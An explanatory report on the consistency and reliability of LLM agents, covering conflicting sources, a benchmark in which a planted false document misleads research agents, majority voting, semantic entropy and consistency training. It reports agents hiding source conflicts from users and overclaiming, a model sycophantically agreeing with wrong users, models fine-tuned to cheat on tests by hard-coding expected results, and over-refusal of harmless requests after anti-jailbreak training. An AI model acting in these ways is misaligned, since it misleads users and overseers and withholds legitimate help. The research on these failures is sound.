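The stricter rule makes more sense for research reports. If an agent picks one source without mentioning the disagreement, the reader can't tell whether it compared the sources carefully or used whichever page came first. This matters little when the reader only wants a release date, but someone deciding whether to buy a company could lose a lot.

Cattan and colleagues also tested plain models, which received the search results instead of searching for them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, the retrieved pages supported 96% of the factual sentences in its responses, but only 68% of the responses suited the type of conflict. On questions where opinions or research findings conflicted, only 36% did, often because the model gave one viewpoint or strongly favoured it. That share rose to 88% when the researchers told the model the type of conflict, so it could write a balanced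 answer but often failed to identify when one was needed. It also hedged on some questions where the sources agreed. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Agents that act on conflicting instructions rarely mention the conflict. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) gave three open-weight models a saved user preference and a company procedure that contradicted each other, such as two different server addresses for the same deployment. In 89% of 1,383 runs, the agent didn't tell the user about the contradiction. When the conflict was about facts or procedures, placing the company's document closer to the task made all three models follow it more often.

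### Conflicts planted in due-diligence files

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, tested agents on 11 due-diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. In each task, an agent reviews folders of documents and writes a report on the red flags. To plant a conflict, they picked a number that recurred in the files, such as a year's revenue, and changed it in only some of the folders. They planted 73 conflicts, five to seven per task, and gave the agents the ordinary instructions.

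Claude Sonnet 5 judged the reports. A report got credit only if it pointed out the discrepancy, compared the figures accurately and called for someone to reconcile them. Mentioning both figures in separate places was not enough.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in three arrangements. In the first, one agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read documents itself or delegate to worker agents. In the third, workers had to read separate parts of the files, while the lead saw only what they passed on. Two runs per model gave 438 chances to flag a conflict in each arrangement:

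| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Lead had both figures | Report had both figures | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 50.2% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| Optional delegation | 62.8% | 54.8% | 25.8% | 24.2% |
| Required delegation | 68.7% | 24.4% | 15.8% | 13.2% |

Agents working alone failed to report most conflicts after reading the files. They had seen both figures half the time but seldom put both in the report. They may never have compared two numbers that appeared far apart in a long set of documents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that they may also have read what they expected to see. In that paper, models that approved a faulty mathematical proof described the faulty step in its correct form.

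When agents were required to delegate, conflicts were lost earlier, because workers often failed to pass on both figures. The workers read both figures between them in 301 cases but passed both on in only 106. If one worker reads that revenue was $50 million and another reads $60 million, neither has a reason to doubt its own figure. Workers left out at least one figure in 73% of cases where different workers had read the two, compared with 50% where a single worker had read both.

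Even when the lead received both figures, it often didn't report the conflict. It flagged 72% of conflicts in its report when one worker supplied both figures, but only 17% when the figures came from different workers. A worker that passes on both figures has probably noticed the conflict and described it. When the figures come from different workers, the lead has to find the conflict by comparing their summaries.

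The ranking of the three arrangements is less certain than these losses. The gap between 16.2% and 13.2% is only 13 conflicts, and Haiku flagged slightly more under required delegation than when it worked alone. Optional delegation did best with all three models, but the GPT models' workers passed on both figures in only one of 146 cases under that arrangement, so their evidence can hardly explain the improvement. The study also left out flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra. Still, even under the best arrangement, the agents missed three in four conflicts when their task was to find red flags.

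### One document with the wrong answer

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests what an agent concludes when one of its sources is false. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records, including certificate dates, arrival times and payment accounts, lead to Brindle Components, but no document states the answer.

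The researchers then add a short trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. The question, the true records and the search tool stay the same, so any consistent fall in accuracy comes from the added document. They ran each model three times under both conditions:

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Correct answers that switched to the false one |
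|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen could solve few of the tasks to begin with, so its small drop doesn't show that it is robust. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell in a different research harness, MiroFlow, where it went from 70% to 22%.

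With the false document present, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. It retrieved the false document and at least one true record on every task, but it retrieved a complete set of records on 16% of tasks, down from 45%.

The researchers use a simple model to show how early stopping can undo an agent that is otherwise competent. Suppose an agent needs m further searches to disprove the false answer, and before each one it has a probability s of stopping and accepting that answer:

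probability of giving the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

With four searches and a 25% chance of stopping before each, the agent gives the false answer 68% of the time. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using it. The researchers did not estimate the chance of stopping for real agents.

Some agents chose wrongly even after retrieving enough evidence to choose correctly. In one run, GPT-5.4 chose the falsely named supplier, although it had retrieved records showing that this supplier's 11:30 shipment arrived at 12:06 and that another supplier met every condition. It had retrieved the late arrival twice in nine searches.

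GPT-5.4 could usually make the comparison when it didn't have to search. Given all the records and the false document together, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. In the matching search run, it had switched to the false answer on 68 tasks. It answered at least 59 of those 68 correctly (91 + 68 − 100) when it was given all the evidence.

A general instruction to check the answer against the evidence raised accuracy from 12% to 28% in that run. Accuracy rose to 67% with a more specific warning that summaries might state an answer directly and that underlying records should take priority. The second result is weaker evidence about everyday use because the instruction describes the trap in advance. Presenting the false claim as an anonymous forum post reduced the share of switched answers from 84% to 54%, so the agent gave some weight to the type of source. Presenting it as an official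 audit made little difference.

The test is designed so that agents can find the false answer on one page but need several pages to find the true one. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer, the share of switched answers fell to 36%. Agents may therefore do better on the open web when a reliable page states the answer plainly. *DRNOISE* grades only a short final answer, so its scores don't show whether the agents mentioned the conflict in their accompanying text.

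### The case of the dropped source

Return to the agent that found both figures for the Norvale trial. It could write either of these reports:

> **Report A:** The trial used 40 buses, according to the operator.
>
> **Report B:** The operator reports 40 buses and the council reports 24. Neither source explains the difference.

Report B is more useful to anyone who needs the right number, but the usual tests of coherence don't reward it:

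| Check | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited figures that their sources support | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Contradictions found by a careful judge | 0 | 0 |
| Contradictions found by a careless judge | 0 | 1 |
| Did it disclose the conflict? | No | Yes |

Report B attributes each fleet size to a source and asserts neither, so a careful judge would score the reports equally, but a careless one would see two figures and mark report B down. Ma and colleagues tell their judge to count opposite descriptions of the same item as a contradiction unless the report brings in new evidence or conditions, which leaves some room for this error. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of disclosed disputes, a report that disclosed ten would receive one false contradiction on average, while a report that left out all ten dissenting sources would receive none.

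Training an agent to lower its contradiction count could therefore teach it to discard evidence. Some systems do this by design, including two of the comparison methods in *ConflictRAG* (2026). One writes its answer from only the top-ranked passage, and the other keeps only passages that are consistent with one another. Both would look coherent even if they had discarded the correct passage.

Checking whether sources support each claim doesn't help if one supporting document is enough. Liu and colleagues instead compare every claim with every document and calculate:

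conflict ratio = contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Suppose two newspapers repeat the operator's figure of 40. Three documents then support report A's claim and one contradicts it, so the report scores 1/4 = 0.25. Lower scores are better. Report B scores 0 if the system treats its first sentence as one claim, because each document supports part of that sentence.

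This measure detects the dropped source only if testers supply every page the agent retrieved, including those it didn't cite. It can also penalise a correct answer, since report A would score 0.25 even if the council's figure of 24 was out of date.

The ratio also doesn't measure how strong the evidence is. If both newspapers copied the press release, the agent has one independent source on each side, not three against one. Zhao and colleagues found this kind of false corroboration in 33% of 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a check for correctness.

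### Scoring discovery and disclosure

A coherence score needs a companion that starts from conflicts the testers know about, because they planted them or because people found them in the retrieved pages. For each conflict, testers should record whether the agent retrieved both sides and whether its report disclosed the disagreement. The two rates multiply:

share of conflicts flagged = share retrieved × share of retrieved conflicts flagged

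In the due-diligence tests, the agent working alone retrieved 50% of the conflicts and flagged about 32% of those, or 16% of all conflicts. With required delegation, the agents retrieved 69% and flagged about 19% of those, or 13% of all conflicts. The overall results are close, but the single agent has more to gain from better searching, while the delegating agents need better communication with each other.

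When a conflict has a correct resolution, testers should also record whether the agent reaches it, because an agent could disclose that the trade review conflicts with the delivery records and still recommend Orison Fabrication.

Zhao and colleagues apply a similar set of checks to an agent's whole trajectory. They first check its citations and whether its sources are independent, then whether it noticed a conflict, attributed each side and weighed the sources sensibly. In the Yuanbao sample, 32 of the 256 answers (12.5%) failed to acknowledge a conflict. That figure probably understates the problem, because the evaluation stops at the first failed check and 112 answers failed before reaching the conflict check. Of the 144 that reached it, 22% failed.

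The stopping rule also distorts the final label, which runs from 1 to 7. An answer that ignores a conflict gets a 4, while one that discloses the conflict but supports its main claim with only one source gets a 2. Testers who care about disclosure should record the result of each check separately.

Scores like these can also be used to train models. Zhao and colleagues used theirs to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed search results. When graded by a separate judge, the share of answers that passed every check up to and including the one for conflicts rose from 19% to 40%.

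The test set also needs questions on which the sources agree. Otherwise, an agent could disclose every conflict by adding "sources differ" to every answer.

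## Does consistency predict correctness?

When a question has only one right answer and an agent gives two conflicting answers, at least one must be wrong. Agreement alone doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because an agent can repeat the same mistake. In most tests, consistent answers are right more often than inconsistent ones, but recent models also give many wrong answers with near-perfect agreement.

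### The most that disagreement allows

Suppose an agent answers a question ten times, giving answer A five times, B three times and C twice. If A is correct, 50% of the runs are correct. If B or C is correct, the figure is 30% or 20%, and if the right answer is something else, it is zero. This gives an upper limit that requires no answer key:

share of correct answers ≤ share of the most common answer

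The limit also holds for averages over many questions. The two runs in *DR Tulu* disagreed on about 88 of 300 questions, so at least that many of their 600 answers were wrong, and their average accuracy was at most about 85%.

Consistency sets no matching lower limit on accuracy, because ten identical answers may all be right or all be wrong. The upper limit also does not hold if a question has several acceptable answers, or if a judge treats two phrasings of the right answer as different.

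### Stable tool choices and success

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Abel Yagubyan tested whether agents that behave consistently also succeed more often. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. In one task, the agent had to find an email, look up a contact and schedule a meeting.

The score for stable tool choice is the order score described earlier, based on the edits needed to turn one sequence into another. The study applies it to the tool names in each pair of runs and averages the results over all pairs. Suppose two runs search the emails, look up the contact and create the event, while a third skips the lookup. The first two match perfectly, and each scores 0.67 against the third, so the average is 0.78.

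The rank correlation between this score and correctness was 0.42. When a model's score on a task was at least 0.90, the median, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the score was lower. The values that agents passed to the tools varied more, but this variation was not significantly correlated with correctness (0.12). Yagubyan suggests that most of it was harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice".

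Part of the link between consistency and correctness comes from the grading, which counted a run as correct only if the agent used every required tool. In the example, skipping the lookup would lower the consistency score and automatically make that run a failure. Grading only the final calendar would avoid this overlap. The reported significance levels fit a sample of about 75 combinations of model and task, not the full 114, so the analysis may have left some out.

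### Could difficulty explain the link?

Hard tasks tend to have more steps, which give an agent more ways to vary and more ways to fail. This could produce a correlation even if consistency had no bearing on success. Suppose an agent gets 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones right, whether or not its tool choices are stable:

| | Stable tool choices | Unstable tool choices |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 80 | 20 |
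| Hard tasks | 20 | 80 |
| Overall success rate | 86% | 59% |

The gap of 27 percentage points is close to the one Yagubyan found, but it arises here only because most of the stable tasks are easy. The study did not control for difficulty.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, did. Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, ten times each. Mehta counted a model as consistent on a question if it used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if it used four or more. The table shows how much more accurate each model was when it was consistent:

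| Model | All questions | Easy questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 points | 16.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 points | 11.2 points |

Difficulty explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Claude answered over 90% of the easy questions correctly whether or not it was consistent, so there was little room for a gap. On the hardest questions, three of the four models were less accurate when they were consistent. In 61 cases a model was consistent on a hard question, and the automatic grader marked the answer wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of those 52 were grading mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul".

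Mehta measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models, including the one under study. Controlling for difficulty this way may also have removed some of the real link between consistency and correctness.

If an agent is unstable because a task is hard, the instability is still a useful warning for someone deciding which answers to check. But making the agent repeat the same steps would not make the task easier.

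### Voting over repeated answers

Majority voting uses agreement to choose an answer. Wang and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2022 as self-consistency. The model samples several solutions to a problem, and a program returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% with one solution to 74.4% with 40.

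Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of a model's answers are right and the rest are spread evenly over seven wrong values, the right answer will win a large enough vote. If 40% of the answers share the same wrong value, that value will win instead. On a yes-or-no question, taking the majority of 11 answers raises accuracy to about 75% for a model that is right 60% of the time, but lowers it to about 25% for a model that is right 40% of the time.

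*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this second outcome "backfire". *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) summarises a test in which voting lowered one model's accuracy on 57% of the science problems in GPQA Diamond and another's on 66%. These figures don't show how much accuracy changed. For example, voting might cut the success rate from 5% to zero on two problems and raise it from 60% to nearly 100% on a third. Accuracy would then fall on most of the problems, but average accuracy would rise.

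A second method, such as running a program to calculate the answer, can override a majority vote among sampled answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes rescues, which replace a wrong answer with a right one, from regressions, which do the opposite. A method with 10 rescues and 2 regressions has the same net gain as one with 30 rescues and 22 regressions, but the latter spoils far more correct answers. If every sampled answer contains the same mistake, choosing a different one can't help.

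In Mehta's tests, voting over three runs did little for agents. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked much better for three of the four models:

| Model | One run | Vote of three | When all three agreed | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
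| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

With this filter, GPT-5 would leave about 45% of the questions unanswered, and these figures imply that a vote would have answered about 70% of those correctly. Agreement among Gemini's answers barely predicted whether they were correct, but the variety of its action sequences predicted failure better than any measure did for the other models.

Mehta attributes the weak effect of voting to early mistakes that commit an agent to the wrong path. Claude's actions were consistent on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama. This may explain why Llama gained the most from voting.

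### Why shared errors defeat agreement

The value of agreement depends on how often wrong answers coincide. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every question, its runs are independent, and two wrong answers to the same question match with probability c. If two of its answers agree, the probability that they are right is:

0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4² × c)

| Chance that two wrong answers match (c) | Probability that two matching answers are right |
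|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 69% |

On a yes-or-no question, c is always 1 because there is only one wrong answer. In the worst case, a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, but is right on only 60% of questions. Agreement between its answers then can't help a user tell which ones are right.

Althoubi measured how often a model's wrong answers match by running two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Each model was compared with itself, so differences in training or size couldn't affect the result. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the 32-billion-parameter model matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons across two models and five benchmarks, though several of the increases were small enough to be chance.

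The models were also wrong less often with reasoning. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. Across all eight models in the study, taking a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, with or without reasoning. Models can therefore make more similar mistakes and still get better results overall, but the remaining mistakes are harder to spot by asking again.

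A more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Participants in a university course, 53 in all, had collected 50 answers to each question in every test. The correlation between agreement among the answers and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59.

On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer to each question in an average of 89% of its responses, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But that answer was correct on 48% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1-mini. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's responses to a question agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

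The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent but no more accurate. In a small test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly less accurate.

Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of the questions. Repeating a multiple-choice question with the options in their original order can't reveal this effect.

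Agreement can still save money by showing when to stop sampling. Stopping once the answers reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples on average, with no increase in errors. This works because extra samples rarely change an already one-sided vote, whether or not the leading answer is right.

### Semantic entropy and steady mistakes

Semantic entropy uses disagreement as a warning of error. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it for free-text answers. A program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates:

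entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, while the earlier split of five, three and two gives 1.03. Farquhar and colleagues aimed the method at "confabulations", which are arbitrary wrong answers, and described these as only a subset of models' false statements. They did not design it to catch a mistake that a model makes every time.

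In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on self-consistent errors, where 15 sampled answers and the model's most probable answer all had the same wrong meaning. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

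The low score follows almost directly from the definition, because the researchers selected errors where the answers didn't vary, and a measure of variation can't detect those. The more informative result is that a classifier trained on the model's internal activity also did worse, with its score falling from 0.92 to 0.79. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

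Common misconceptions cause a similar problem, because a model may have learned them too. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that target such misconceptions, semantic entropy scored only 0.58 in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026).

Asking a different model may help detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Ding found more overlap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both were wrong on 14 of 46 science questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those 14, compared with about five expected by chance.

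The two results aren't directly comparable because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had only three wrong options. Some of the shared errors may also come from faults in the test. All four models in that comparison rejected the official answer to six questions, and on one of these they all chose the same alternative.

### What the 73% in the ChatGPT study means

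For *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from marketing and management papers were true. They sent the same prompt ten times for each hypothesis and compared the answers with the papers' findings. In the 2025 test, which used GPT-5 mini, ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, but it correctly identified only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the research had not supported.

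ChatGPT's ten answers matched on 86.8% of hypotheses, which is the paper's figure for consistency. It judged 72.9% of hypotheses correctly all ten times and 13.9% wrongly all ten times. SciTechDaily reported that ChatGPT was consistent in about 73% of cases, which leaves out the hypotheses it always judged wrongly. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* correctly reported 72.9% as the share that ChatGPT judged correctly every time.

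The accuracy of each group follows from these figures:

| ChatGPT's ten answers | Share of hypotheses | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 86.8% | 84% |
| Mixed | 13.2% | About 54% |

Mixed answers were little better than a coin toss, so disagreement was a useful warning. Unanimity was much weaker evidence of correctness, because unanimous answers were only four points more accurate than the overall 80%. On 100 of the 719 hypotheses, all ten runs gave the same wrong answer.

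Many of these errors probably came from a tendency to answer "true". Accuracy was 80% overall but 16.4% on the unsupported hypotheses, so at most 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported (0.76 × 100% + 0.24 × 16.4% ≈ 80%). A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been perfectly consistent and at least 76% accurate.

Cicek and colleagues adjust for guessing by assuming that chance alone would give 50%, which reduces the 80% to an "effective accuracy" of 60%. This adjustment is too generous when most of the right answers are "true" and the model nearly always answers "true". Kappa would be at most about 0.23 if calculated from the actual mix of answers. Cicek and colleagues also note that a study's failure to support a hypothesis doesn't prove the hypothesis false, so some of ChatGPT's apparent errors may not be errors.

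### Models that imitate people

When a question has no right answer, a change of answer does not prove an error. This matters for synthetic surveys, in which researchers give a model a description of a person and ask it to answer as that person would. Real people sometimes change their answers when a question is repeated or reworded, so a realistic imitation should too.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung et al., 2026) compared human respondents with nine plain models, most of which had their reasoning mode switched off. On questions about values, people gave the same answer to different paraphrases of a question about 85% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did so 100% of the time.

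Suppose a survey designer tests two wordings of a question on one of those eight models. The model would give identical answers, and the designer might conclude that either wording will do. But about 15% of real respondents' answers could change with the wording, and if the changes mostly went in one direction, they would shift the survey's result.

When a personality questionnaire repeated an item word for word, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Seven models were more consistent than people, with Gemma repeating its answer 99% of the time, but Qwen was less consistent, at 54%.

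The models could also be too logical. In another task, respondents said how much they would believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed with it. About 48% of people lowered their belief at least once as the scientific consensus grew, but no model did. On opposing personality statements, Scout endorsed both sides or rejected both about 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people. Yet it repeated its answers more reliably than people did.

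Chidichimo and colleagues therefore score each model by its distance from the human result. By that standard, a model that agreed with itself on 70% of the paraphrases would score the same as the models that agreed with themselves on all of them.

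## Can an agent pass a consistency test without being reliable?

A refund agent that refuses every request is perfectly consistent. It gives the same answer when a customer repeats a request, rewords it or misspells it. If 90% of the requests in a test deserve a refusal, the agent is also 90% accurate.

### Always the same answer

Training can accidentally produce a model that is consistent but unreliable. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. For one X-ray, it answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" but "no" to the equivalent question "Is pleural fluid present?" When the researchers trained it only to give matching answers to paraphrases, it learned to say "yes" to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

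Training the model on the correct answers as well fixed this. On 158 questions, rewording then changed the answer 4.4% of the time, down from 14.6%, while accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 82.3%. Unlike training on consistency alone, this fix requires an answer key.

Testers can catch a constant answer by pairing each rewording with a controlled variant, a small edit that changes the right answer. Suppose a shop refunds purchases made within the last 30 days. The original request says the customer bought a kettle 20 days ago, the rewording says the same thing differently, and the edit changes 20 days to 40. The table gives the expected scores of four imaginary agents on many such sets of three prompts:

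| Agent | Same answer after rewording | Different answer after edit | All three answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Decides at random | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Applies the rule backwards | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Is right 95% of the time | 90.5% | 90.5% | 85.7% |

Averaging the first two columns would give a score of 50% to both the agent that always refuses and the one that decides at random. The agent that applies the rule backwards, refunding only late purchases, passes both comparisons but is wrong every time, so the test still needs the last column.

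The edits also have to cover every condition in the policy. An agent that checks only the date would pass this test and still refund items the policy excludes.

### One score for stability and sensitivity

*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a test of stability with a test of sensitivity. It evaluates "System One" models, which choose from a list of options in one step without writing out their reasoning. Software can use such models to route requests or pick an agent's next action.

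To measure order stability, the researchers show each question with its options in the original order and in 12 other orders. The score, S, is the share of reorderings in which the model keeps its original choice, corrected for chance as kappa is. With four options, random picks would match 25% of the time, so a model that keeps its choice 85% of the time scores (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.80.

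To measure sensitivity, they show each question twice, once complete and once with the correct option removed. Each time, the model gives a probability that no correct option is present. The AUROC is here the chance that a question without its correct option gets a higher probability than a complete one, with ties counted as half:

null discrimination N = 2 × AUROC − 1

An AUROC of 0.75 gives an N of 0.50. The combined reliability score is √(S × N), which is about 0.63 for these values of S and N, and it is zero if either S or N is no better than chance. A model that always gives the same probability has an AUROC of 0.5 and an N of 0, so its combined score is zero no matter how stable its choices are.

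A model can get a high combined score without choosing correctly. Order stability (S) compares a model's choices only with each other, and for nearly all the models, the score for detecting missing answers (N) comes from a separate yes-or-no question. A program that always picked the alphabetically first option would have perfect order stability, and if it could also detect missing answers, it would score well overall. One real model, Jeva-4B, has an S of 1 because it scores each option separately, so the order of the options can't affect its choice.

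Fourteen of the 18 models scored above 0.8 on stability, while null discrimination ranged from near chance to about 0.8. Stability mostly rose with performance, and models switched answers far more often on questions they had originally answered wrongly. Null discrimination followed performance only loosely, so it adds more information to an accuracy score than stability does. JevAny-27B had the highest combined score but ranked eighth in performance.

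These tests change the options, not the wording, and cover single decisions instead of whole runs. For a research agent, testers could take a stored collection of pages, delete the ones that contain the answer, and check whether the agent reports that it can't answer.

### Stored answers and fixed decoding

Developers can also raise repeat consistency with a cache, which stores the answer to a prompt and returns it whenever the same prompt arrives. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly. Without a cache, two runs on the same prompt agree 68% of the time. With a cache, they always agree, but about 20% of the stored answers are wrong, and everyone who sends one of those prompts gets the same wrong answer.

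A reworded prompt doesn't match the stored one, so the agent generates a new answer, and its answers to the two wordings still agree only 68% of the time. Some caches avoid this by also returning the stored answer for prompts with a similar meaning. That raises rewording consistency, but it can create a worse fault. The requests about kettles bought 20 and 40 days ago are nearly identical, so the cache might give the second customer the first customer's approval.

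Setting the temperature to zero has a similar limit. It removes most of the variation between identical runs, but the model may still answer differently when a request is reworded. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it, and still found that many models were sensitive to superficial rewording. They also warn that testing at zero may overestimate reliability if an agent needs a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that adjusting the sampling can't make a model give the same information across wordings, and proposes training it to do so.

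### Training for consistency

In consistency training, developers train a model to answer altered prompts as it answers the originals. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of this method at Google DeepMind. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, and a jailbreak is text that gets a model to fulfil a request it would normally refuse. In both cases, the model behaves well on the plain prompt and badly once someone adds to it.

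Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues:

1. The model answers a plain prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4".
2. The developers add something that should not affect the answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
3. They fine-tune the model to give its answer from step 1 to the altered prompt.

The current version of the model always generates the target answers, so no one has to write them. A second method, activation consistency training (ACT), matches the model's internal activity instead of its words. As the model reads the part of the prompt that both versions share, its activity has to stay close to what it was without the addition.

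These additions go beyond rewording because they put pressure on the model. The researchers tried both methods on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without tools, and the two methods reduced sycophancy about equally. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, resisted a user's wrong suggestion 49% of the time before training and 64% after ACT.

Against jailbreaks, BCT was much stronger. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share of successful attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. A model that refused everything would score even better, so the researchers also tested harmless requests that look harmful. The table gives Gemini's averages over two test sets of each kind, with an imaginary model for comparison:

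| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini after BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Gemini after ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% |

BCT substantially increased refusals of harmless requests, so part of its success came from refusing more often in general. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would correct this. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two sets of harmless requests together contain only 191 prompts, all chosen to look suspicious.

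### When the original answer is wrong

Consistency training copies mistakes as readily as correct answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly. On reworded versions, it answers 70 correctly, including 65 of those 80 and 5 of the 20 it had missed. If training makes every reworded answer match its original answer, accuracy on the rewordings rises to 80%. But the model now gets 20 questions wrong under both wordings, including five it used to answer correctly when reworded.

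Models may fairly often get a question wrong that they would get right if it were worded differently. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answered a question correctly under at least one paraphrase, and that in the worst case over 23% of answers changed between right and wrong.

Irpan and colleagues recognise that the method could make a model consistently unsafe. For the jailbreak training, they kept only prompts where the model refused the plain request and answered the altered one.

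Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model already has a fault. At the UK AI Security Institute, they fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows how BCT and ACT changed the average rate of each fault, in percentage points:

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
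| Cheating on tests, such as hard-coding the expected results | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broadly harmful behaviour after narrow training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The reductions in the first two rows were consistent across runs, as was the rise in sycophancy under ACT. The other three changes could be due to chance.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens unstable faults and strengthens stable ones. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the cheating took many forms. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only four faults. Retraining models on their own answers without any consistency step also reduced cheating, by 7.1 points, so the consistency step may not explain all of the reduction.

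Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their result and Google DeepMind's to their models often giving sycophantic answers even to the plain prompts, which the models then learned to copy in training. Sycophancy rose mainly in base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions, by an average of 19.8 points in one comparison. It barely changed in the instruction-tuned versions (−0.2 points). Most people use instruction-tuned models, but some developers apply consistency training before that stage. They therefore recommend searching for harmful behaviour both before and after consistency training.

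### A score used in training

Once developers have trained a model on a consistency test, a high score is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. The model may have learned to ignore irrelevant additions in general, or only the kind in its training data.

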